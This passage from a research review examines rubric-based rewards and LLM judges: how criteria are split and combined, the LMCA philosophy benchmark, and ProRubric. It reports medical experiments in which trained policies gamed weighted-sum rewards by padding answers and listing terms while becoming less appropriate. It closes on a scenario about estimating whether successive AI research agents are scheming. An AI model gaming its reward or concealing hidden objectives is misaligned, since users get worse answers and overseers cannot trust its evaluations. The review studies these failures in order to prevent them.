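On ASQA, the difference came from partly supported answers, where GPT-4.1 was 30.5 points more accurate with the holistic prompt. Perhaps the judges could check individual claims well enough but made mistakes when combining those verdicts into one for the whole answer. The experiment split the answer into claims rather than splitting quality into criteria, so it is only indirect evidence about rubrics.

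*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) tested separate standards on writing by language learners. GPT-4.1's complexity ratings had a correlation of 0.848 with the reference scores for complexity, while its ratings of the writing as a whole had a correlation of 0.927 with those same scores. A human rater showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.737 for complexity ratings and 0.763 for overall ratings. This suggests that splitting makes a judge less accurate, but a halo effect in the reference scores could also explain the results. If a general impression influenced every reference score, another general impression would predict those scores well.

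Other methods have succeeded by splitting the judgement. *SESSE* (2026) finds cases that a holistic judge got wrong, groups the reasons for the errors, and turns them into narrower questions for the judge to use on new pairs. Without any training, it was competitive with specially trained judges on RewardBench. *Prosa* (2026) describes an earlier method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, that splits broad criteria into finer ones and removes any that overlap or conflict. Its developers found that this made judges more accurate on several open-ended tasks.

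Gunjal and colleagues got better training results when the judge scored all the criteria at once than when it scored them separately, so giving a judge criteria can help even without separate scoring. But neither approach guarantees a safe reward. Liu and colleagues' policies still exploited a non-reasoning judge that had a rubric.

### How finely to split

The usual advice is to make every criterion atomic, meaning that it tests exactly one thing. Experts followed this rule when writing *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for finance and law. Mehta and colleagues warn that applying it literally makes the reward worse. They aim for the smallest unit that is still meaningful, which they call maximum viable atomicity.

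The bicarbonate rubric illustrates the danger. One criterion requires the reply to recommend about 150 mEq over four hours. An author could split this into four criteria: the reply gives a dose, the number is about 150, the unit is mEq, and the period is four hours. A reply that recommended 150 mEq in ten minutes would fail the original criterion but pass three of the four new ones, even though the advice was dangerous.

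Mehta and colleagues offer this as design guidance and haven't tested it on its own. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with rubrics that had a median of 19 criteria, and the share of criteria it met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. They didn't train a comparison model on more finely split rubrics, and leave open which of their design choices mattered.

Weng and colleagues give similar instructions to the model that writes their rubrics. They tell it to include criteria about how the parts of an answer work together, such as whether later content builds on earlier conclusions, and not only list things the answer should mention. They also tell it to drop any criterion that adds almost nothing to the others. Dropping such criteria makes sense statistically, because a judge will probably make many of the same errors on two criteria that test nearly the same thing.

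Criteria that require more thought can be harder to apply consistently. *Autorubric* (2026) used keywords to classify the criteria behind 2,793 verdicts. The rate of disagreement was 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis, compared with about 21.5% overall and 14.8% for criteria that asked for a list of items. The last group had only 27 verdicts, and keywords are a crude way to classify criteria, so the figures are only suggestive.

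Mehta and colleagues test whether a criterion is clear enough by first comparing the judge's verdict on a reference answer with the author's. They then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and check whether the judge's does too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the phrase "his heart" as a violation. Defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds fixed the problem. This test can show that a judge applies a criterion correctly, but not that the list of criteria captures what makes a poem good.

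### Rating philosophical arguments

Experts rated both the parts and the whole in the dataset of philosophical arguments described earlier, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Their ratings can be used to examine the effect of splitting more closely.

Cooper and colleagues ask raters to assess arguments rather than conclusions. Philosophers have settled few of their major debates, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Bob might object that this conflicts with common intuitions about the trolley problem, where saving several people means killing one, or that it runs into problems when infinite amounts of good are at stake.

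People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the trolley objection attacks something more central, while the objection about infinity is easier to make rigorous. Context also makes the arguments easier to rate. If Alice has said she is only discussing finite cases, the objection about infinity becomes almost irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues add that rating an argument on a specific dimension is sometimes easier than rating it as a whole.

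Their raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1. The table shows these scores for the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument. According to the failed critique, the hidden "ought" is in the report of her belief, while according to the successful one, it is in the claim that all her beliefs are true. The expert scores come from the main rater, Emery Cooper.

| Dimension | What it measures | Expert, failed critique | Expert, successful critique | Claude Opus 4, failed critique |
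|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | The share of the critique that is true | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | The share that contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
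| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The failed critique is clear, concise and addresses a central part of the argument. It would score 4/6, or 0.67, on a rubric that averaged the six parts and counted the absence of dead weight as 1. The expert gave it 0 overall because those strengths don't matter if the objection is wrong.

Splitting the judgement didn't correct Opus 4's error either. The model wrongly accepted that a report of somebody's belief contains an "ought", which raised the scores it gave for strength, correctness and overall quality by 0.9 to 1 each. Averaging can't correct a misunderstanding that affects all the important scores.

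### Why strength and centrality are multiplied

Centrality measures how much of the position would fall if the attacked claims were false, and strength measures how far the critique shows that they are false. Their product is the share of the position that the critique refutes. For example, if half of a position depends on the attacked claims and a critique half refutes them, it refutes a quarter of the position, whereas averaging the two scores would give 0.5. The average would also be 0.5 for a critique that attacks a claim the whole position depends on but fails completely, even though the product is 0.

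Cooper and colleagues show how to calculate centrality from probabilities. Suppose that under some position, X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and either one would establish Z. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X would lower this to 50%, a third less, so a critique that attacks only X has a centrality of about 1/3.

Another reason to use the product of centrality and strength is that raters can agree about a critique overall but score the two separately in different ways. Suppose a critique shows that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails some test, and claims without good reason that the test is extremely important. One rater may think the critique attacks the whole case for approval voting, which makes it central but weak. Another may think it attacks only the claim that approval voting passes the test,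 which makes it strong but not central. Both raters have understood the critique and may think equally little of it.

The ratings of a real critique of approval voting are an example of how this can work. The critique is that approval voting still forces people to vote strategically.

| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
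| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength scores span 0.39, but the overall scores span only 0.08. The first two raters differ on both parts but reach the same overall score. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product when they compare a model's scores with people's. A judge trained to match only the strength scores would partly learn how different raters split the same opinion into parts.

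### Agreement on the parts and on the whole

To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues had four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, while two others rated some of them. The raters then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences. Before the discussion, each rater's average distance from the final consensus was between 0.08 and 0.13. Afterwards it was between 0.06 and 0.07. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was at 0.17. Half the weight in this measure goes to the overall rating and half to the parts, so we can't tell from it whether people agree more on the overall rating or on the parts.

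In the approval voting example, raters agreed more on the overall score than on the separate criteria. In another example, the reverse was true for some of the criteria. The position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference can do that. The critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that it would be odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. All four raters gave the critique 1 for centrality, 1 for single issue and 0 for dead weight. Their strength scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.83, and their overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78.

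The separate scores showed that the raters disagreed about whether the comparison was convincing, but most of that disagreement carried over into the overall score. A developer could make the reward more reliable by giving more weight to dimensions on which raters agree, but here that would mean giving less weight to whether the argument works.

The largest disagreements mostly came from different readings of the position or the critique. Raters also differed over how much detail a refutation needs. Raters often disagreed about correctness because one of them had misjudged the proportion of true claims, and these disagreements were usually easy to settle. Discussion brought nearly all the large disagreements down to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters with opposite views about a conclusion largely agreed on how strong the critique of it was.

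Cooper and colleagues conclude that rating arguments instead of conclusions makes judgements much less subjective, though not fully objective. The raters knew the rubric well and had time to discuss it, so people without that preparation might agree less. Rating is also slow, taking at least several minutes per critique and sometimes more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*.

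### How close models are to the ceiling

By August 2026, LMCA contained 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings. The model's ratings on the other six dimensions don't count towards the score.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, estimate from the agreement between experts that an ideal judge would score about 85. They report that the best models still score well below that, and loosely expect scores to start levelling off near it in about a year.

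LMCA makes up 60% of an index that also includes a test of whether a model's beliefs are consistent and a set of questions about decision theory, each weighted at 20%. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, at 73.6, while the estimated ceiling was 91. The other two benchmarks can contribute at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA.

### A judge trained only on overall ratings

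An August 2026 post, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, describes an attempt to train a better judge on LMCA. The starting model was Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. It read a position and a critique, then gave a rating from 0 to 9 without writing any reasoning first. The final score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

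The researchers trained the model only on the experts' overall ratings. They taught it to put most of its probability on the expert's rating and some on nearby ones, which also allowed for uncertainty in that rating. If they had required only its average predicted score to match the expert's, the model could have done this for a middling rating by splitting its probability between very low and very high scores.

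To test the judge, they compared its ranking of critiques of the same position with the expert's. If the expert gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.2, the judge's error was 0 for ranking them in the same order, 0.35 for rating them equally, and 0.7 for reversing them. In the 2025 version of the dataset, random ratings had an average error of 0.173.

The researchers split the dataset into training and test sets in five ways, and the trained judge had a lower error than the original model in all five. On average, it closed about half the gap with Claude Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one split, they also trained the judge for longer.

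| Judge | Test error, English | Test error, Mandarin translation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 passes over the data | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| After 12 passes | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Longer training cut the English error by about half, even though the researchers trained on only 262 critiques after setting some of the data aside. This suggests that the model already had much of the ability it needed. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because the researchers used only one split of the data.

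Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 model-written critiques at 0.1 or less. The original model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, while the trained judge scored none that high. For 42 equally poor critiques written by people, the share fell from 10% to zero.

The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident writing for good reasoning. But the dataset's creators used other models as judges to help choose the model-written critiques, and that process favoured critiques that judges tend to overrate. The 29% figure may therefore exaggerate how often the model would make this mistake on ordinary critiques.

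The trained judge could also have learned to rate critiques by recognising who wrote them. A judge could score well on LMCA this way, because Cooper and colleagues warn that its model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. Such a judge would be little use in training a policy, because a model writes every answer.

The researchers reworded the critiques to test for shortcuts, and the trained judge kept its advantage over the original model, so it is unlikely to have only memorised particular wording. The test is weaker evidence that the judge follows the reasoning, because the original model's ratings also barely changed after rewording, even though it overrated bad critiques. A judge could still rely on cues that survive rewording, such as the number of points a critique makes. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse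 than the original model on two of the five splits, though the table suggests that longer training might fix this.

The researchers have so far tested only the judge's static accuracy and have not yet trained a policy on its scores. They expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, because a policy could probably exploit the judge's weaknesses in many ways without reasoning better.

The result shows that a judge can learn a holistic score for a very fuzzy task from a few hundred expert ratings. It doesn't show that holistic training is better than training on the separate dimensions, because the post doesn't include a judge trained on them. A direct comparison would use the same model and critiques to train two judges, one predicting only the overall rating and the other predicting the parts as well. Since raters separate strength from centrality in different ways, the second judge should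 probably predict the product of the two.

Even the holistic judge may have benefited from splitting. Under LMCA's instructions, raters start with strength multiplied by centrality, then adjust the overall score for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material. The judge received only the final score, but the experts had split the judgement into parts to produce it.

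## Can scores on separate criteria be combined safely?

LMCA's raters multiply strength by centrality, so a critique that refutes nothing earns no credit for attacking an important claim. Most rubric rewards add the verdicts instead, usually as a weighted average. Success on some criteria can then make up for failure on any other, so a policy can raise its reward without doing what matters most.

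### How minor criteria offset a critical one

Suppose a rubric for the patient with chest tightness has one critical criterion, worth 5 points for saying when to call an ambulance, and ten minor criteria worth 1 point each. Five of the minor criteria are related to the critical one, such as listing the warning signs, and the other five cover matters like diet and follow-up appointments. Answer A meets every minor criterion but never says when to call an ambulance. Answer B meets only the critical criterion and the five related to it.

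| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical criterion (5 points) | 0 | 5 |
| Five companions (1 point each) | 5 | 5 |
| Five other minor criteria (1 point each) | 5 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 10/15 | 10/15 |
| Score if the critical criterion and its companions count only together | 5/15 | 10/15 |

Summing the scores would make GRPO treat answers A and B as equally good. If the critical criterion and its companions add points only when an answer meets all of them, A loses the companions' 5 points and B keeps all its points.

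A developer could also give the critical criterion more weight. At 11 points, it would outweigh all the minor criteria combined. But if every answer in a group misses the critical criterion, it adds nothing to any of their scores, whatever its weight, and the policy learns only from the minor criteria. This would usually be the case for a policy that rarely gets the decision right.

### Higher scores, worse answers

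*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which this seems to have happened. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions, with a weighted sum over roughly 30 criteria per question as the reward. They then measured rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Rubric coverage is the score on criteria written for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training. These check whether an answer gets the decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

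Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who tracked only coverage, the usual measure, would have seen steady progress. The researchers then repeated the training, saving copies of the smaller model along the way, and found that most of its drop in appropriateness happened within the first 50 of 300 steps.

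One test conversation consists of the words "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which is that an emergency referral not be too wordy or indirect. In another case, the policy wrote more than 2,000 characters before advising a call to 911.

The researchers also had two judges compare the answers without a rubric. In pairs where a judge chose the same answer in both orders, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna 94%. So the fall doesn't depend on the doctors' criteria alone.

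### Other possible causes

The trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so length is an obvious possible cause. The researchers tested a change aimed at length and several other changes, all of which kept the weighted sum.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
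| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same, with critical criteria counting triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| The same, with a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model | 27.7 | 27.9 |
| The same, with a penalty four times as strong | 28.4 | 49.3 |

Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness. Trimming alone wasn't enough, but length may still have contributed to the problem, since the answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The strong drift penalty restored most of the appropriateness, mainly by keeping the policy from changing much.

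A different judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the trained models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. The training data don't seem to be the cause either. The researchers trained a model to imitate answers from a related dataset, each the highest-scoring of six candidates on the rubric. The model's appropriateness rose to 66.3, and its coverage was about as high as that of any policy trained by reinforcement learning.

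That last result weakens the case for rubric rewards in general, since plain imitation did better on both measures. It also fits the research on overoptimisation. By Gao and colleagues' formula, choosing the best of six answers shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of only about 0.96 nats, so a flawed score can do little harm. However, the same imitation training lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, by 5 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger.

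### Grouped criteria with failure clauses

In ProRubric, the researchers' remedy, a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups before training. Each group covers one phase of handling a case and carries the combined weight of its criteria. The judge gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it.

One training question comes from somebody with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria, with weights that add up to 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognising the emergency (59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). Each group ends with a failure clause, which describes a flaw that fails the whole group however good the rest is. For example, the first group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

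The effect on incentives appears in a derivative. Let pᵢ be the chance that the policy meets criterion i, let wᵢ be its weight, and let W be the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward rises with pᵢ at a fixed rate:

wᵢ / W

If criterion i belongs to a group with combined weight W_g, and the policy meets each criterion independently, the rate becomes:

(W_g / W) × the chance of meeting all the other criteria in the group

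The table applies both formulas to the chest tightness rubric, for a policy that meets each companion criterion 90% of the time.

| Criterion | Sum | Grouped, critical criterion met 5% of the time | Grouped, critical criterion met 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical criterion | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| One companion | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| One unrelated minor criterion | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

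While the policy usually misses the critical criterion, improving on a companion criterion adds about a third as much reward as it would if the scores were simply summed. Once the policy usually meets the critical criterion, the reward for completing the group becomes much larger. The reward for unrelated criteria doesn't change because the group scores are still added together, so a policy can still make up for a low score in one group with a high score in another.

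Grouping can also make the reward too sparse. If the policy met one of the companions only 5% of the time, the rate for the critical criterion would fall from 0.39 to 0.02. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compares had identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them.

### Testing the reward on edited answers

A developer can look for these incentives before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how much each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. The last column shows the results for whole-list scoring, which worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

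| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric | Whole list, one score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Paraphrasing changed every reward by about a point, so smaller changes mean little. With the weighted sum, removing an answer's most important advice and adding the name of one relevant item could raise its reward by about 6 points. Grouping removed the bonus for naming items, and failure clauses penalized the needless test heavily.

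No reward penalised the loss of the key recommendation by much. The untrained model's answers may have already failed most of the relevant groups, so deleting the advice could not lower their scores much further. Grouping reduced the reward for padding more than it increased the reward for the right decision.

### What grouping recovered

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Appropriateness, GPT-5.6-luna |
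|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 33.7 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 14.4 |
| Grouped, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 22.4 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 20.3 |
| Whole list, one score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 21.6 |

As measured by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. ProRubric and whole-list scoring each recovered 38%, but whole-list scoring needs no groups or failure clauses. With the larger model, whole-list scoring reached 47.6 and ProRubric 45.8. Giving partial credit within each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the researchers don't claim that strict conjunction is best. These results are evidence against scoring criteria separately and adding up the scores, but they support holistic judgement with a rubric as much as they support grouping.

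ProRubric's small lead over plain grouping may not be real. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and scored the answers, and GPT-5.6-luna scored ProRubric slightly below both simpler methods. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores changed by less than two points when another model wrote the groups, so bias towards its own wording is unlikely to explain much of the lead.

Every method in the table left the policy's answers less appropriate than the untrained model's. ProRubric's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. When judging without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model over ProRubric in 80% of decided pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric in 67%. No clinician scored the trained policies. On other HealthBench answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts match doctors' nearly as well as doctors' match each other's (0.62 compared with 0.65), but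 it does worse on complex responses.

Combining ProRubric with the weaker drift penalty gave a better compromise between appropriateness (48.0) and coverage (30.5). The same penalty barely helped the weighted sum. A developer might therefore need both a better aggregation rule and a limit on how far the policy drifts.

### Why some subjects suffered more

The researchers repeated the comparison in other subjects, using four general criteria for appropriateness: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user, leaves out unhelpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns come from further tests on edited answers.

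| Subject | Change after training on the sum | Change after ProRubric | Extra reward from the sum for naming an item | Extra reward from the sum for unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medical rubrics often require only that an answer mention something, so a policy can raise its score by listing terms. Science rubrics require things like a derivation, which a policy can't fake by naming a concept. But adding correct material that nobody requested raised the reward in every subject, so a policy can be rewarded for writing too much even where listing terms doesn't earn credit.

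The writing results don't fit the pattern, because policies improved even though those rubrics also rewarded extra material. The researchers don't resolve why. The science rubrics had only about 7.5 criteria per question, far fewer than the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form.

In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them as a whole recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. ProRubric did slightly worse than summing the criteria on ResearchQA, a test of research questions that rewards broad coverage. Summing is reasonable when users want an exhaustive list.

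### Criteria that nobody wrote

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a similar reversal but explained it differently. They argue that the rubrics leave out important ways an answer can be bad, and that the policy drifts towards answers with those flaws.

They first separated this problem from mistakes by the judge. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge in medicine, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

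The stronger judge didn't prevent the reversal. On medical questions, the three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

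Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 12,956 criteria by what they asked the judge to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check whether claims are true or forbid something undesirable carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose by 14.9 percentage points for the first kind and fell by 2.0 points for the second. The imbalance in weight is understandable because someone writing criteria can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead or ramble. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is a possible true reward that the list completely fails to capture.

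This evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of settings. They didn't add the missing criteria to see whether the problem went away. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar test, in which the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user.

| Reward | Appropriateness | With the added criterion |
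|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Whole list, one score | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Adding the new criterion improved the weighted sum almost as much as grouping had, and combining it with another aggregation method helped more than either change alone. These gains are probably larger than a developer could expect, because the criterion measures nearly the same thing as the doctors' criteria in the test. Still, they suggest that both explanations are partly right and that aggregation is only part of the problem.

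The two explanations are also hard to separate because a failure clause both changes how criteria combine and adds a rule that the original rubric lacked. A judge that gives one overall score can apply unwritten standards, which may be why whole-list scoring penalised the needless test although no criterion forbade it. The clearest evidence for the aggregation explanation is therefore the 8.9-point gain by the policy trained on groups with the original wording.

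### Stricter ways to combine verdicts

A gate is a harsher version of grouping. In their system for questions about images, Yu and colleagues set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, uses a milder rule, where an agent that breaks a strict criterion gets a penalty score on that dimension alone. In the chest tightness example, Yu and colleagues' gate would give answer A a reward of zero and leave B's score unchanged.

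*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses criteria that matter only if the answer first meets another criterion. In the bicarbonate example, an explanation of why doctors correct only part of the deficit is worth little if the answer then recommends the full dose. The method builds a graph of these dependencies for each rubric and uses it to reduce credit for criteria whose prerequisites the answer probably fails. This is more precise than grouping, but it requires a person or model to identify the dependencies correctly.

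*Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes the simpler approach of leaving out criteria at random during training, so the policy can't rely on any particular one. But if all criteria have equal weight, this doesn't change an answer's expected score, so meeting minor criteria can still make up for failing a critical one on average.

Strict rules depend heavily on the judge's accuracy. If a judge is right about each of six criteria 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, an answer that meets all six will pass a rule requiring all six only 74% of the time. Asking for one verdict on the whole group avoids multiplying those errors, but the judge may then credit answers that meet only part of the group. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and found that 36% had several requirements, only some of which the answer met. Grouping simple criteria creates compound ones like these,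 so a policy might learn to satisfy just enough of each group to pass.

### Weighting criteria by how well they distinguish answers

The weights themselves can also mislead. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing, where some exam questions reveal more about a student than others. Their Rubric Response Theory (RRT) gives each criterion a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. An answer of quality z meets the criterion with probability:

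Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the probability is 50% when quality equals difficulty. RRT finds the value of z that best fits all the verdicts on an answer, assuming that most answers are near average, and uses that value as the reward. A small network predicts a and b from the question and the criterion's text, and keeps learning from verdicts on the policy's latest answers.

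Suppose three criteria all have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a discrimination of 2 and the others 0.5. An answer one unit above average meets the first criterion 98% of the time and each of the others 69% of the time. For an answer one unit below average, the figures are 2% and 31%. Answer A meets only the first criterion, and answer B meets only the other two. An equally weighted sum gives A 1/3 and B 2/3. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, RRT gives A +0.22 and B −0.22, so A ranks above B.

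Yazdani and colleagues trained policies on four sets of rubrics covering medicine, science and other tasks. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 policy, RRT raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 points compared with GRPO on the usual weighted sum. With two other policies, the differences were only −0.2 and +0.1 points. RRT can also choose which criteria to check. When it checked half of them, it scored within 0.1 points of the usual method checking all of them. The evidence that RRT reduces judging is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves quality, especially as each result comes from a single training run.

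RRT assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion, so it may not solve the problem in the medical experiment, where the trained policy met more criteria as its answers became less appropriate. In Yazdani and colleagues' tests, RRT's answers were consistently shorter than those from ordinary GRPO, which is encouraging. Policies trained with RRT on medicine and science also met slightly more criteria than ordinary GRPO's on HealthBench and ResearchQA, by an average of 0.1 to 0.7 points. But those scores, like coverage in the medical experiment, are based on the share of criteria met, so they could rise while appropriateness fell. High discrimination also doesn't mean that a criterion is important. If hardly any answers say when to call an ambulance, the model may learn little about how well that criterion separates them.

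Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that equal weights don't give criteria equal influence when the judge gives graded scores. If a judge typically scores +10 or −10 on a clear criterion and +2 or −2 on a vague one, the clear one has five times the effect. Evening out these gaps made rankings worse. In one test, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching the small gaps also enlarged the noise in them. Limiting how much any one criterion could contribute worked better. But Fan and colleagues count an answer as better if it meets more criteria, so by their standard answer A, which meets ten, beats answer B, which meets six. Their method makes the addition more accurate, but they don't examine whether the scores should be added in the first place.

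### When agreement and training point in different directions

The case for groups and gates seems to conflict with results from OpenAI's ARGO, which searched for rubrics that reproduce a reward model's preferences. The rubrics lost their caps and fixed weights as they came to agree more closely with the reward model. Shan and Shao describe a similar trend in rubrics that evolve during training, where simpler rules that generalise better replace brittle gates.

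This may be partly because ARGO was imitating a reward model that gives one overall score, which can let strengths offset failures. For example, ARGO found that the reward model preferred concrete deliverables despite minor inaccuracies. A rubric with a strict rule about accuracy would disagree with that reward model in exactly the cases where the rule was useful.

Agreement also depends on how often each kind of answer appears in the test. Suppose a flexible rubric ranks 92% of ordinary pairs correctly, but only 20% of pairs in which one answer is padded and misses the critical point. A gated rubric ranks 88% of ordinary pairs and 95% of padded pairs correctly. If 1% of pairs are padded, the flexible rubric is more accurate overall, at 91.3% against 88.1%. If training raises that share to half, the gated rubric is more accurate, at 91.5% against 56%. The two are equally accurate when about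 5% of pairs are padded, and a policy that gains reward by padding could pass that point quickly. By then, a search guided by agreement on existing answers, where padding is rare, would already have removed the gate.

ARGO's final rubrics left the judge to weigh the criteria itself, much like the whole-list scoring that matched ProRubric in medicine, so the two lines of work conflict less than they seem to. Both support using a judge that reads the criteria together rather than a formula that adds them up. But training on that kind of judge's reward still lowered the medical policy's appropriateness by 17 points.

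## What can correct a judge when the right answer is unknown?

The researchers in the medical experiment kept the doctors' criteria out of the reward, so they could use those criteria to see that training had made their policy worse. The hardest fuzzy tasks have no such check, because the experts who would write it make systematic mistakes. A developer can therefore train a judge on the best human judgement available and still have no way to see where the judge goes wrong.

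### When approval hides errors

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine this problem in a case where mistakes could do great harm. In their scenario, AI agents take over much of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. Each generation of agents studies the next and helps estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

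Their argument starts from the point that developers can't safely give a model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Developers have to rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about behaviour in more dangerous situations. That judgement is a fuzzy task, and experts can be wrong about such things for a long time. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea. Physics could recover from that delay, but developers who trust a false safety estimate may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

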